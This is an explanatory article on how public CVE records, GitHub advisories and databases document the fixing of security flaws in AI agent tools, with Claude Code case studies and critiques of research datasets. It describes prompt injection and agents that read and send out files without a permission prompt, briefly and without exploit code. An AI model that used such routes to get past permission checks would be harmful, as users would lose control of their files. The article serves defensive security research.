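# Public repositories and security advisories as evidence of how AI developers fix agent vulnerabilities

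## How a flaw in an agent tool becomes a public record

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it run commands on a computer, edit files or browse the web. This software is called an agent tool. Agent tools include frameworks for building agents, small servers that give a model extra functions, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and changes a programmer's files. Like all software, agent tools have security flaws, and a developer who fixes one usually leaves public traces, such as a change in the code, a new release, a security notice or an entry in a public database. Researchers use these traces to judge how quickly and completely AI companies and open-source projects fix the flaws that outsiders report to them. The records exist mainly to get users to update, so using them as evidence of a developer's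 conduct takes some knowledge of who writes each one and when.

### The barriers in an agent tool

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a code file, and a model that reads them may follow them as if they came from the user. Developers cannot count on the model to recognise every planted instruction, so they add controls that restrict what the model's commands can do on the computer.

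The safeguard users know best is the permission prompt, which asks for approval before the agent runs a risky command. Constant prompts would be tiresome, so developers keep a list of commands they consider harmless enough to run without approval. In 2025, Claude Code's list was too broad. *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context. The attack relied on prompt injection, but the recorded flaw is the failure to require confirmation for those commands.

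A sandbox is a technical limit on the files and network addresses a program can reach, and it does not depend on the user's attention. It fails when the program reaches something outside that limit. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), an analysis by a monitoring company's research team, mentions two such failures from 2025, one of which involved a symbolic link, a file that points to another place on the disk.

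A tool also has to check the text a model passes to it, such as a file name or a search term, before using it. If the tool pastes that text straight into a command line, anyone steering the model can run their own commands. Datadog's researchers count this old fault, called command injection, among the recurring problems of AI development tools.

Many of these functions come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. These servers often run on the user's machine with the user's access to files, so a carelessly written one is dangerous.

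### One flaw, from report to alert

The flaw CVE-2025-52882 went through most of the usual stages. Claude Code connects to code editors such as Visual Studio Code through extensions that act as MCP servers. Datadog Security Labs found that the extension's server accepted connections without any proof of identity, so a hostile web page open in the programmer's browser could connect to it and read local files. The flaw came from the lack of an ordinary identity check, not from a failure of any of the three barriers.

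The dates below come from three sources. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, has a copy of the full CVE record, the public entry that gives a vulnerability a standard identifier. OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) reproduces the entry in GitHub's database. The third source is Datadog's account. GitHub is the largest host of software projects, and a project's page there is its repository.

| Step | Who decides | Written trace | Date for CVE-2025-52882 |
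|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The finder | E-mail, private form or bounty ticket | None public |
| Triage | The developer | Internal notes, perhaps a draft advisory | None public |
| Code change and release | The developer | A commit and a new version (1.0.24) | 13 June 2025 (release) |
| Reservation of a CVE identifier | GitHub | A number without public content | 20 June |
| Repository advisory | The developer | A notice on the project's own page | 23 June |
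| GitHub review | GitHub | An entry with named packages and versions | 23 June, 21:22 UTC |
| CVE record | GitHub, as assigner | The public CVE entry | 24 June, 20:01 UTC |
| NVD entry | A US government agency | A copy, sometimes with added analysis | 24 June, 20:15 UTC |
| Alert | GitHub, automatically | Messages to owners of dependent projects | None public |

The empty cells at the top make it hardest to measure speed. Discovery rarely leaves a public trace. The finder then writes to the developer's security address, fills in GitHub's private reporting form, or uses a bounty platform such as HackerOne, which takes in reports for many companies and handles the rewards. Each of these channels records dates that outsiders can't see. The CVE record for this flaw has a field for how it was discovered, but the entry is "UNKNOWN". Without the report date, nobody can calculate the response time,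 which is the interval from the report to the release that fixes the flaw. Sometimes another account supplies the date. Datadog's researchers, for example, write that a flaw in MCP Inspector, a related Anthropic program, was reported on 26 March 2025 and patched on 13 June, 79 days later.

Finders mostly accept this secrecy because of a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately and keeps quiet for a time, the developer prepares a fix, and the two agree when to publish. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) list an embargo period and an agreed publication date among the common elements, though the programme imposes no particular policy. Embargoes are getting shorter. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company's window will drop in 2027 from 90 days to 30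 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic is making the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. These deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, so they don't limit how long Anthropic may take to deal with a report about Claude Code.

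At triage, the developer decides whether the report describes a vulnerability. Many developers publish a scope rule, a written statement of which kinds of report they treat as vulnerabilities. A report that falls outside it may never reach a public database, even if the bounty platform has a record of it. Under the CVE Program's own guidance, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to those settings should not. A default list of permitted commands that is too broad therefore qualifies, but harm to a user who knowingly switched off the permission prompts probably does not.

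If the developer accepts the report, programmers write the fix and record each change to the code as a dated commit. On GitHub, they can work in a temporary private fork, which is a hidden copy of the project. Publishing the advisory deletes that copy, according to GitHub's *Publishing a repository security advisory*, so outsiders may later find the finished change but not the earlier attempts. The release date usually measures protection better than the commit date, because a commit doesn't protect users until they can install it. Even a release may not be enough, as when Claude Code updated its extensions automatically but users still had to restart their editors.

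The advisory appeared ten days after the release. A developer may have a good reason for this publication lag, since an advisory also informs attackers, and the ten days gave the automatic update time to spread. If a fix is nearly ready, GitHub's *Repository security advisories* advises maintainers, the people who run a project, to wait for it before disclosing the flaw. Maintainers write the repository advisory themselves, including the severity, the affected versions and the version that contains the fix. If they leave out the fixed version, GitHub's alerts warn users of a flaw without offering a safe version. The repository's owners, security managers and administrators can publish the advisory and edit it afterwards. The public sees only the current text, so two researchers who collect the same advisory a year apart may hold different data. Developers also release some fixes without an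 advisory.

The reservation date in the table is not a reliable substitute for the missing report date, because CVE identifiers can be reserved early or late in the process of fixing a flaw. A project can ask GitHub for an identifier while its advisory is still a private draft. GitHub usually reviews the request within 72 hours and reserves a number, which has no public content until the advisory appears. For this flaw, GitHub reserved the number a week after the patch. According to its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) in many cases reserves one early, once it has confirmed the issue and begun work on it.

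The CVE Program does not allow a CVE record to be the first public disclosure of a vulnerability. It tells the assigning organisation to publish the record within 72 hours of disclosure, and preferably within 24. GitHub published this record a little under 23 hours after the entry in its own database.

### Who may assign a CVE identifier

The CVE Program delegates the work of assigning identifiers to several hundred CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which include software companies, open-source foundations, national response teams and bug bounty providers. Each CNA has a defined scope, and the one whose scope best fits the flaw, often the product's developer, has the right of first refusal. This gives developers considerable but not complete control over their own records. If a flaw is already public and the developer declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising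 body called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, direct another authority to act. If the flaw is still secret, the person who wants the identifier has to open a dispute. A CNA may not refuse merely because the product is an AI system.

GitHub assigned CVE-2025-52882 because Anthropic was not yet a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026. GitHub cannot assign identifiers to a project that another CNA covers, so wherever Anthropic's scope covers its own agent tools, Anthropic now decides first whether to assign one. Claude Code records from before and after that date may therefore have different assigners, and perhaps reflect different assignment practices.

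OpenAI is also a CNA, with a fairly narrow policy. It generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, and usually not to server-side issues. The flaws must be exploitable, important, and discovered by people outside its standard internal security processes. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own content rules, are out of scope. Under this policy, even a serious flaw should produce no CVE record if OpenAI's own engineers find and fix it in the normal course of work.

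Google has merged its separate CVE numbering authority for open-source software into its main one and takes requests through its bug bounty programme. Radical Notion's *What is a CNA (CVE Numbering Authority)?* names Microsoft as the authority for its own products. Microsoft's security listing also includes flaws in open-source libraries that its products contain. Microsoft's *Security Update Guide Supports CVEs Assigned by Industry Partners* (2021) explains that, since 2021, the listing has had a field for the assigning authority to cover these cases. The first example was a library inside Visual Studio, with an identifier from MITRE, the non-profit that acts as the CVE programme's secretariat.

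The assigner's name is becoming a less reliable guide to whose software had the flaw. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets terms under which leading AI companies can assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other people's products. If the supplier is not itself a CNA, they can assign and publish an identifier after 72 hours, provided no other authority has done so. A researcher who counts records by assigner would attribute these flaws to the company that found them rather than the supplier. The pilot runs for six months before a review.

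### What the national database adds, and since 2026 often omits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The NVD takes in every CVE record, usually quickly. The entry for CVE-2025-52882, for example, appeared about fourteen minutes after the record itself. The database was valuable to researchers because NIST's analysts then added their own severity score and a standard list of affected products, a step called enrichment. Two days after publication, the entry for CVE-2025-52882 was still marked "Awaiting Analysis".

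NIST has since stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, it did not clear the backlog (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited in real attacks, flaws affecting federal systems, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). Other flaws still get an entry, but NIST does not schedule them for immediate analysis. It moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the assigning authority has supplied one.

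When the developer of an agent tool is its own CNA and NIST adds no score, the severity on record may be only the developer's estimate. Other databases do not provide an independent check, because they copy and rework the same text. CVE-2025-52882 is scored 8.8 out of 10 ("high") in the CVE record, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) rates it 9.3 ("critical") under an older version of the same scoring system.

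### The two routes into GitHub's database

GitHub keeps a central Advisory Database, separate from the notices on individual project pages, and most research on open-source fixes starts there. An advisory can enter the database from the project or from the NVD. If the project's maintainers publish a repository advisory, GitHub's staff check it and add it to the database as a reviewed advisory, mapped to named packages and versions. CVE-2025-52882 came this way. GitHub also automatically imports NVD entries as unreviewed advisories, which its staff may or may not review later. GitHub reviews advisories from projects faster, and the project route has become the main one. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) linked 44.3% of a sample of reviewed advisories from July 2022 to August 2025 to a repository advisory, and 80.1% of a more recent sample.

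Publication dates alone do not show which route an entry took. Anthropic probably wrote GitHub's database entry for the flaw in Claude Code's list of permitted commands, since the text includes thanks to the reporter under his HackerOne name and mentions Claude Code's own automatic updates. The dates, however, suggest the second route, because the NVD published the flaw on 16 August 2025 and GitHub's entry followed on 18 August. Segal and colleagues avoid this problem by checking whether an entry links to a repository advisory.

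Some advisories are never reviewed. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) gives three reasons an advisory may be unreviewed: the review is still pending, the text describes no valid vulnerability, or the flaw affects no supported package. The last reason matters most for agent tools, because GitHub reviews flaws in packages from a dozen supported ecosystems, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and an agent installed as a desktop application or a browser comes from none of them. Even a reviewed advisory may list only part of a product in its structured fields. The advisory for CVE-2025-52882 maps the flaw to the npm package for Claude Code but mentions the plugin for JetBrains editors, which has its own version numbers, only in the prose, so a program that reads the structured fields will miss the plugin.

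The review also affects who hears about the flaw. GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, sends warnings only for reviewed advisories, and it sends them to repositories that depend on the affected package. A programmer who has only installed a coding agent on a laptop would get no such warning and would have to rely on the tool's automatic update.

### Three kinds of public repository

How much a researcher can check depends on what the developer has put on the project's page, if there is one. Some repositories contain the full source code, including that of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Segal and colleagues counted 629 reviewed advisories for OpenClaw among the 35,774 in GitHub's database in September 2026, more than for any other project. When the source code is public, a reader can find the commit behind a fix, see which lines changed and when, and test whether the change removes the vulnerability.

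Other repositories look similar but contain only releases, user complaints and notices, not the product's code. Claude Code's repository was like this when Datadog's researchers studied CVE-2025-52882. The patch was not readily available, so they downloaded the npm packages published before and after the fix, unpacked the compressed code and compared the two. They found that the new version required a secret token from anyone who tried to connect. This method is laborious, and it shows only which release contained the fix, not when the programmers wrote it or whether they tried something else first.

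A hosted service, which runs entirely on the developer's computers, may have no repository at all. The developer can repair it without any action by users and so has less need to tell them. The CVE Program has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, but OpenAI has a rule against identifiers for server-side issues, so researchers can expect little public record of them. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* concerns Atlas, a browser that users install, and names the version that fixed the flaw. An attacker would also have needed a weakness in OpenAI's web forum, but this server-side issue appears only in the record's description. Records for purely hosted agents are rare. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* has one from July 2025 for Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and another for ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT has no version number that users could check, the second record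 describes the affected system as ChatGPT "through 2025-03-30".

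## How researchers assemble a set of agent vulnerabilities

The public databases have no category for agent tools, so researchers studying how developers fix agent flaws must first build a collection from CVE records, GitHub advisories and project pages. They choose projects or search terms, query the databases, discard irrelevant records, merge duplicates, find the code change behind each fix and sort the flaws by hand. These choices can greatly change which flaws are included. In February 2026, two teams ran almost the same search, and one collected 24 flaws and the other 53.

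### Choosing projects or search terms

Some researchers start from a list of projects. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) took the 230 open-source components listed by Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They searched for the components' names in the NVD, GitHub's Advisory Database and OSV, checking only the fields that identify the affected product. Searching only those fields keeps out records that mention a component in passing, but the collection is still limited to what Huntr lists and so contains no closed products.

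For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) chose projects by popularity. They searched GitHub for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol", ranked the results by stars (users' bookmarks) and screened them by hand. They excluded lists of servers, development frameworks, agents that only connect to servers, and projects in which MCP was a side feature, which left 100 MCP servers. Lin, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Evolvable Dataset for Model Context Protocol Ecosystem and Security Analysis*, had collected around 14,000 servers by the middle of 2025, so the sample is less than 1% of what existed even then. Popular servers have more users to notice flaws and probably more people to fix them, so the sample is a poor guide to the thousands of small servers.

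Other researchers start with a keyword search. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. Their keywords included general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", the term "mcp", and the names of companies, models, agent frameworks and databases. The search returned 295 advisories affecting 133 packages.

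A package can match a keyword without having much to do with language models, so the team read the documentation of all 133. They asked whether each package would lose its purpose without its support for language models, and judged that 84 would. Those 84 packages had 226 advisories. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often appear alongside language models. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little or no connection to language models. They included wasmtime, which runs programs in the WebAssembly format. Some of the 84 are not agent tools either, such as vLLM, which runs models but does not by itself let them act.

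A narrow keyword can miss relevant vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Plugin Autoloading* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-59828, describes a flaw that let plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, run from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. The description calls Claude Code an "agentic coding tool" and contains neither "MCP" nor "LLM". A search for "MCP" would therefore miss it, though Shifat and colleagues' list would catch it through the word "claude".

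### Two searches for "MCP"

He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in records disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026. Most of the work was excluding unrelated records, because the abbreviation also has meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare.

| Step in He and colleagues' filtering | Records removed | Records left |
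|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | | 119 |
| Remove duplicates and entries marked as reserved or rejected | 11 | 108 |
| Remove records whose description does not mention MCP in an AI context | 72 | 36 |
| Remove records not tied to a specific MCP component or product | 8 | 28 |
| Remove incomplete or unconfirmed records | 4 | 24 |

To test the filters, two researchers reviewed 30 of the excluded records and approved every exclusion. (The paper also gives their agreement as 96.7%, which would be 29 out of 30 and is hard to reconcile with unanimous approval.) The review is a reasonable check on whether the filters discarded too much, but it can't reveal MCP flaws missing from the original 119 records, and there is good reason to think some were.

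He and colleagues write that they retained all known high-severity MCP cases identified in public advisories. Yet their 24 cases leave out two well-known flaws that they cite themselves, CVE-2025-49596 in Anthropic's MCP Inspector and CVE-2025-6514 in a program called mcp-remote. If the 2025 identifiers are sorted as text, character by character, so that 9654 comes after 69256, every one in the dataset falls at or after CVE-2025-66414, and both missing flaws fall before it. The search results were probably cut off partway through a list sorted this way, before anyone had applied a filter. The paper describes no such cut-off, and readers can spot the pattern only because He and colleagues published their identifiers.

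Shi and colleagues searched the NVD for "MCP" in the same month and got 116 records. Two of them read the results and kept 35 that directly concerned open-source MCP servers. He and colleagues had a broader target, and their 24 flaws comprise 11 in servers, 8 in client programs that connect to servers, and 5 in the software kits developers use to build both. The two teams therefore had very different numbers of server flaws, even though their searches returned similar totals of 116 and 119. The searches may well have returned different records. Shi and colleagues' main worked example is CVE-2025-5276, a flaw in a server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. It is missing from He and colleagues' dataset and falls in the part of the alphabetical list that they seem not to have reached.

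The two sets differ in their findings as well as their size. Command injection accounts for 7 of He and colleagues' 24 flaws (29%) and 27 of Shi and colleagues' 53 (51%). Part of the difference may come from labels, since He and colleagues have a separate category for remote code execution, and part from their inclusion of clients and kits. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without the rejected records from both searches, so percentages from either set are best read as descriptions of that set.

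The other 18 flaws in Shi and colleagues' collection came from issues, the public threads in which users report problems to a project. They searched their 100 chosen repositories for security advisories and issues, using the words "security", "vulnerability", "vulnerabilities" and "vulnerable". The 25 advisories they found overlapped with the NVD records. Most of the 147 issues were irrelevant, but they reviewed them manually and found the 18 valid reports, which brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

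So a study that relied on CVE records alone would miss about a third of the collection. The real share for MCP servers could be higher, because the team searched for issues only in 100 popular projects and would have missed any that described a security flaw without using one of the four words. It could also be somewhat lower, because the researchers, rather than a CVE Numbering Authority, judged these 18 reports to be valid. An advantage of issues over private reports is that their dates are public, and Shi and colleagues use these dates to measure how quickly maintainers respond.

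### Merging duplicate records

A single flaw can have a CVE record, a GitHub advisory and an OSV entry, so a search of several databases will count it several times. Ma and colleagues retrieved 1,489 records from GitHub, 550 from the NVD and 1,751 from OSV, 3,790 in all. They first merged records that listed each other's identifiers as aliases. Then they looked for records that linked to the same issue, commit or pull request (a proposed change to the code) and manually checked those without such links. This left 2,888 distinct vulnerabilities.

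The method works well when several databases describe the same advisory, but less well when a developer publishes two advisories for what may be one flaw. On 19 November 2025, eight weeks after the record of the Yarn flaw in Claude Code, a second record appeared as CVE-2025-65099. MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025) again describes Yarn plugins that run before the user has agreed to trust a folder. Both records give version 1.0.39 as the fix and 7.7 as the severity score. They differ slightly, since the September record concerns Yarn 2.0 and later and the November one Yarn 3.0 and later. But GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) has practically the same text as GitLab's entry for the earlier flaw, and both credit Benjamin Faller, Redguard AG and Michael Hess with the report.

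These may be two closely related flaws or one flaw with two numbers. Automatic merging would keep the records separate because they have different CVE numbers and GitHub advisories, and no shared commit link. Anyone counting Claude Code's vulnerabilities has to decide whether to count one flaw or two, and should explain how they decided. The second record can also mislead readers about when the fix was made, because it became public in November, and the September record shows that the fixed version had existed for at least eight weeks by then.

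### Errors in dates

In the dataset from He and colleagues, 14 of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities are dated January 2025, when the protocol was only weeks old, mostly because of how the team processed the dates. For 20 of the records, the team's sources gave only a year. The team's software recorded these as 1 January of that year and added a separate marker to show that the date was imprecise.

The paper explains this and advises caution about monthly figures, but it still describes the seven records in January 2026 as the next clear burst. That burst is largely an artefact too. Only four records in the set have a date more precise than a year, and three of them are the ones from September and December 2025, so at least six of the seven January 2026 records had only a year.

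The CVE numbers roughly show when the flaws actually became public. At least ten of the fourteen "January 2025" records have higher numbers than CVE-2025-65099, which GitHub reserved on 17 November 2025. CVE numbers don't follow the calendar strictly, but flaws with such high numbers almost certainly date from the last weeks of the year. The team could have avoided this problem by taking dates from the official CVE records. The record for CVE-2025-59828, for example, gives the publication time to the millisecond.

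Exact dates can also mislead if they record the wrong event. A GitHub advisory has separate fields for when it first appeared in GitHub's database, when it was published in the NVD and when GitHub finished reviewing it, but none for when the vulnerability was fixed. To get closer to the fix date, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* adds the release date of the package's first patched version, taken from a public index of package releases. When an advisory covered several packages, the researchers used the first one listed, so the date may be wrong for the others.

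GitHub's own record-keeping can also distort a timeline. In June 2022 it imported a large stock of old NVD entries, so a chart of advisories by publication date shows a spike that month unrelated to how many flaws people were finding. Segal and colleagues start their historical comparison group after the import. They also removed 84 advisories from their comparison groups because the date of first publication was missing or, impossibly, fell after GitHub's review. A similarly simple check of He and colleagues' data would have caught flaws dated months before GitHub reserved their numbers.

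### Linking an advisory to its fixing commit

An advisory usually names the version that contains the fix, but a researcher who wants to study the change needs the commit. Many advisories and CVE records link to it, but many don't.

In *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find the fixing commits for all 235,341 records then in the NVD. Three people first worked through samples by hand. They found the fix for over 86% of the records that linked to a code repository, but for under 14% of those with only other links. The team then automated the search and extended it to six other security databases and the projects' own GitHub repositories. They ultimately found commits for 26,710 records, or 11.3% of the total.

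The situation is better for open-source software than that figure suggests, because the NVD also covers closed products whose commits are not public. Some of the links the researchers found were also wrong. In the samples they checked, about 87% of the commits from NVD links were correct, as were 88% of those from other databases, but only 73% of those found by searching repositories. A study that searches repositories to fill gaps therefore gains cases but also includes more errors.

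GitHub's reviewed advisories are a better starting point because they name packages. Still, Segal and colleagues could not identify a GitHub repository for 4,431 of the 35,774 advisories they collected, and another 117 belonged to repositories that were no longer public. From the rest, the team extracted all 25,956 links to GitHub commits and kept the 25,601 that had a readable repository name and a full commit identifier. They required the full identifier because a shortened one can match more than one commit.

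Even a full commit identifier can match more than one project, because a fork, a separate copy of a project, shares its past commits with the original. To avoid linking a change to the wrong project, Segal and colleagues required the repository to match as well. This rule excluded 11 possible links, mostly because a project had changed its name or owner, or because the advisory cited a fix in someone's personal fork.

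Searching the commits has the same problem with ambiguous words. Segal and colleagues were looking for fixes that AI coding agents, such as Devin, had helped write. Of the 498 advisories their program first picked out, 29 were included only because a human contributor's first name was Devin. Nearly all of these involved the same person, whose work on one project appeared in many advisories.

Even a correct link may not lead to the original fix. Advisories sometimes cite a backport, which applies the same repair to an older version, or a commit that adds a test or prepares a release. Segal and colleagues did not sort the commits by role. A commit that contains a fix can also include changes unrelated to security, which Ma and colleagues removed by hand. Without this step, a researcher may mistake a small repair in a large commit for a major rewrite.

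For some agent tools, there is no public commit to find. The CVE record for the Yarn flaw in Claude Code links only to Anthropic's advisory. GitLab lists more references, including the project's front page, several vulnerability databases and Yarn's documentation, but no commit. An automated analysis published by the security company Miggo could not find the patch, in part because the advisory did not link to one, and so could not identify the vulnerable functions. A more persistent search would probably not have helped, because Claude Code's repository did not contain the product's code, as Datadog's researchers had found.

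A study that requires a public commit excludes closed products such as Claude Code, so its results describe open-source maintainers. The dataset from He and colleagues has no commit links yet, though they mention that links could be added. Shi and colleagues could classify the repair for 41 of their 53 flaws. The other 12 are still useful for measuring delays, but not for judging the quality of the repairs.

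### Labelling the flaws by hand

Most records already have a label for the type of flaw, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of programming and design errors that MITRE maintains. The labels should identify the underlying mistake, but people apply them inconsistently. The September record of the Yarn flaw in Claude Code has two labels, one for including functions from an untrusted source and one for missing authorisation, while the November record is labelled as code injection.

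Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, checked the labels of 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities against the descriptions, advisories and code changes. They used an AI system that chose the best label from the evidence and then judged the existing one. The existing label exactly matched the system's choice in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, it was different but defensible, because many categories in the CWE catalogue overlap. The system judged that the label contradicted the evidence in 3.6% of cases. It picked the right label in only 85 of 100 test cases, so some of the disagreement must come from its errors. But the researchers reviewed all 564 apparent contradictions by hand and confirmed 434.

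One recurring mistake was to label the consequence of a flaw instead of its cause. A record might be labelled "exposure of sensitive information" when the programmer's error was to reuse a value that encryption requires to be unique. Accuracy also varied more between the organisations that assigned the identifiers than between years, programming languages or levels of severity. A change of assigner, such as Anthropic's move to assigning its own CVE identifiers in July 2026, could therefore distort comparisons over time by changing the mix of labels even if the flaws stayed the same.

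Shifat and colleagues point out that a GitHub advisory has no field to show whether a language model plays any part in a flaw. The CWE label doesn't show this either. In one advisory they discuss, an attacker's prompt shapes the input that a model gives to a tool, and the tool passes that input on to be executed. The command injection label correctly describes the error in the tool's code but leaves out the path through the model. It would be the same if the input came from an ordinary web form. Researchers therefore have to read the descriptions to find flaws that prompt injection can reach.

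Shifat and colleagues classified 100 advisories, drawn at random from the 260 whose packages had a definite or possible connection to language models. They used a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Two people labelled each advisory separately, choosing one or more risks, and then settled their differences. They assigned prompt injection to 18 advisories and "excessive agency", which means giving a model too much power to act, to 20. The largest category, with 44 advisories, was supply-chain risk, a broad heading that covers weaknesses in third-party components.

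Before they discussed their differences, the two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. This statistic measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers usually regard 0.76 as substantial agreement. The team also reported a second measure, Gwet's AC1, at 0.95. The two can differ this much when most categories are rare. For example, if each annotator assigns a certain risk to 10% of advisories and they agree on 95% of all advisories, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, mostly on advisories that neither marks with that risk. Kappa would then be only 0.72. AC1 puts chance agreement at 18% in this example and comes to 0.94. Both measures are valid, but kappa is a better warning that the annotators may have disagreed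 about a fair number of the rare cases. Prompt injection appears in only 18 advisories, so a few changed labels would matter.

High agreement also does not mean that the annotators asked the most useful question. Shifat and colleagues sorted packages by whether they exist to serve language models, while Ma and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs the model to exploit each flaw. Five security researchers traced the route from the attacker's input to the vulnerable operation, labelled each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. They judged 116 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities in their collection to be related to language models, and the attack depended on the model's behaviour in only 41 of these. The number is conservative because they left out cases without enough evidence, but such flaws were also rare in an earlier dataset they examined, at 11 of 1,229.

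About two thirds of the 41 flaws involve injected commands, code or database queries, and 51% are rated critical. The other 75 resemble ordinary software flaws, such as careless handling of file paths and web requests. A researcher who treats every advisory for an AI package as an agent vulnerability will therefore study mostly conventional bugs.

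## Measuring how quickly flaws are fixed

Studies of vulnerabilities often report a "time to fix", but they do not all measure it between the same dates. For one flaw in Claude Code, the time to fix is 2, 11 or 93 days depending on which dates a researcher picks, and each figure is correct for the interval it measures.

### Five intervals

Exposure time runs from the first release that contains a flaw to the first release that fixes it. Nobody may know about the flaw for much of that time, so a long exposure time may only mean that no one looked for it. Response time runs from the report of the flaw to the release that fixes it. It is the fairest measure of a developer's speed because it starts when the developer learns of the problem, but the report date is often missing.

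Publication lag is the time from the fixing release to the public advisory, and the developer largely controls it. Review lag is the time from an advisory's first publication to GitHub's review of it, and it depends on GitHub's staff. Uptake time is the time from the fixing release to the day a particular user installs it. It varies by user, so a study can only report a distribution, such as the share of users who have updated after a week.

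A user is at risk from the day they install a vulnerable version to the day they install a fixed one, and none of these intervals measures that period. A developer can answer a report within hours while most users stay vulnerable for months.

### The dates of one flaw

No single source has all the dates for CVE-2025-55284, the flaw in Claude Code's overly broad list of permitted commands. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who found the flaw, gives the dates of his report and Anthropic's answer in his Embrace The Red blog post *Claude Code*. The security company Snyk's page on the package, *@anthropic-ai/claude-code vulnerabilities*, lists version release dates, and Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) give the day the product first appeared. The remaining dates come from the official CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network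 Exfiltration* (2025), and from OSV's copy of GitHub's entry.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | First release of Claude Code, 24 February 2025 | Version 1.0.4, 28 May | At most 93 days |
| Response time | Rehberger's report, 26 May | Version 1.0.4, 28 May | 2 days |
| Publication lag | Version 1.0.4, 28 May | CVE record, 16 August | 80 days |
| Review lag | CVE record, 16 August, 01:27 UTC | GitHub's review, 18 August, 18:46 UTC | 2 days 17 hours |
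| Uptake time | Version 1.0.4, 28 May | Each user's own update | Unknown |

The exposure time is an upper limit because nobody has published which version introduced the flaw. GitHub's entry lists every version before 1.0.4 as affected and marks the first affected version as unknown, so the only safe assumption is that the flaw was there from the beginning.

Rehberger writes that the fix is in the product from version 1.0.4, which came out on 28 May, and that Anthropic told him on 6 June that it had fixed the flaw. A reader who had only his post would probably count to the later date and put the response time at 11 days. There is no public explanation for the nine-day gap. Anthropic may have been checking the change, or somebody may have updated the ticket late. When a study has only the date on which the developer told the finder, that date is best treated as an upper limit.

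Two days is very fast, and Anthropic's frequent releases helped. Snyk lists 20 versions of Claude Code between 19 May and 5 June, so a finished fix never waited long for a release. A project that publishes a new version every two months could write the same fix just as quickly and still have a much longer response time.

The publication lag of 80 days is also slightly uncertain, because these sources don't include the date of Anthropic's own advisory. Given the CVE Program's 72-hour rule, the advisory probably came out no more than a few days before the record. GitHub reserved the identifier only on 12 August, eleven weeks after the fix. Mistaking the CVE record's date for the date of the fix would give a response time of 82 days instead of 2.

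The advisory date is no better as a starting point. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tried to measure how quickly developers patch the engines that isolate agents' code from the rest of a computer. In two years of advisories for three such engines, runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the patched release always came out on the same day as the advisory, so the median and 95th percentile of "days to patch" were both zero. They rightly treat this as an artefact of coordinated disclosure, which ties the advisory to the patch. For CVE-2025-55284, the same method would give minus 80 days, because the patch came out before the advisory.

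### Two studies of time to fix

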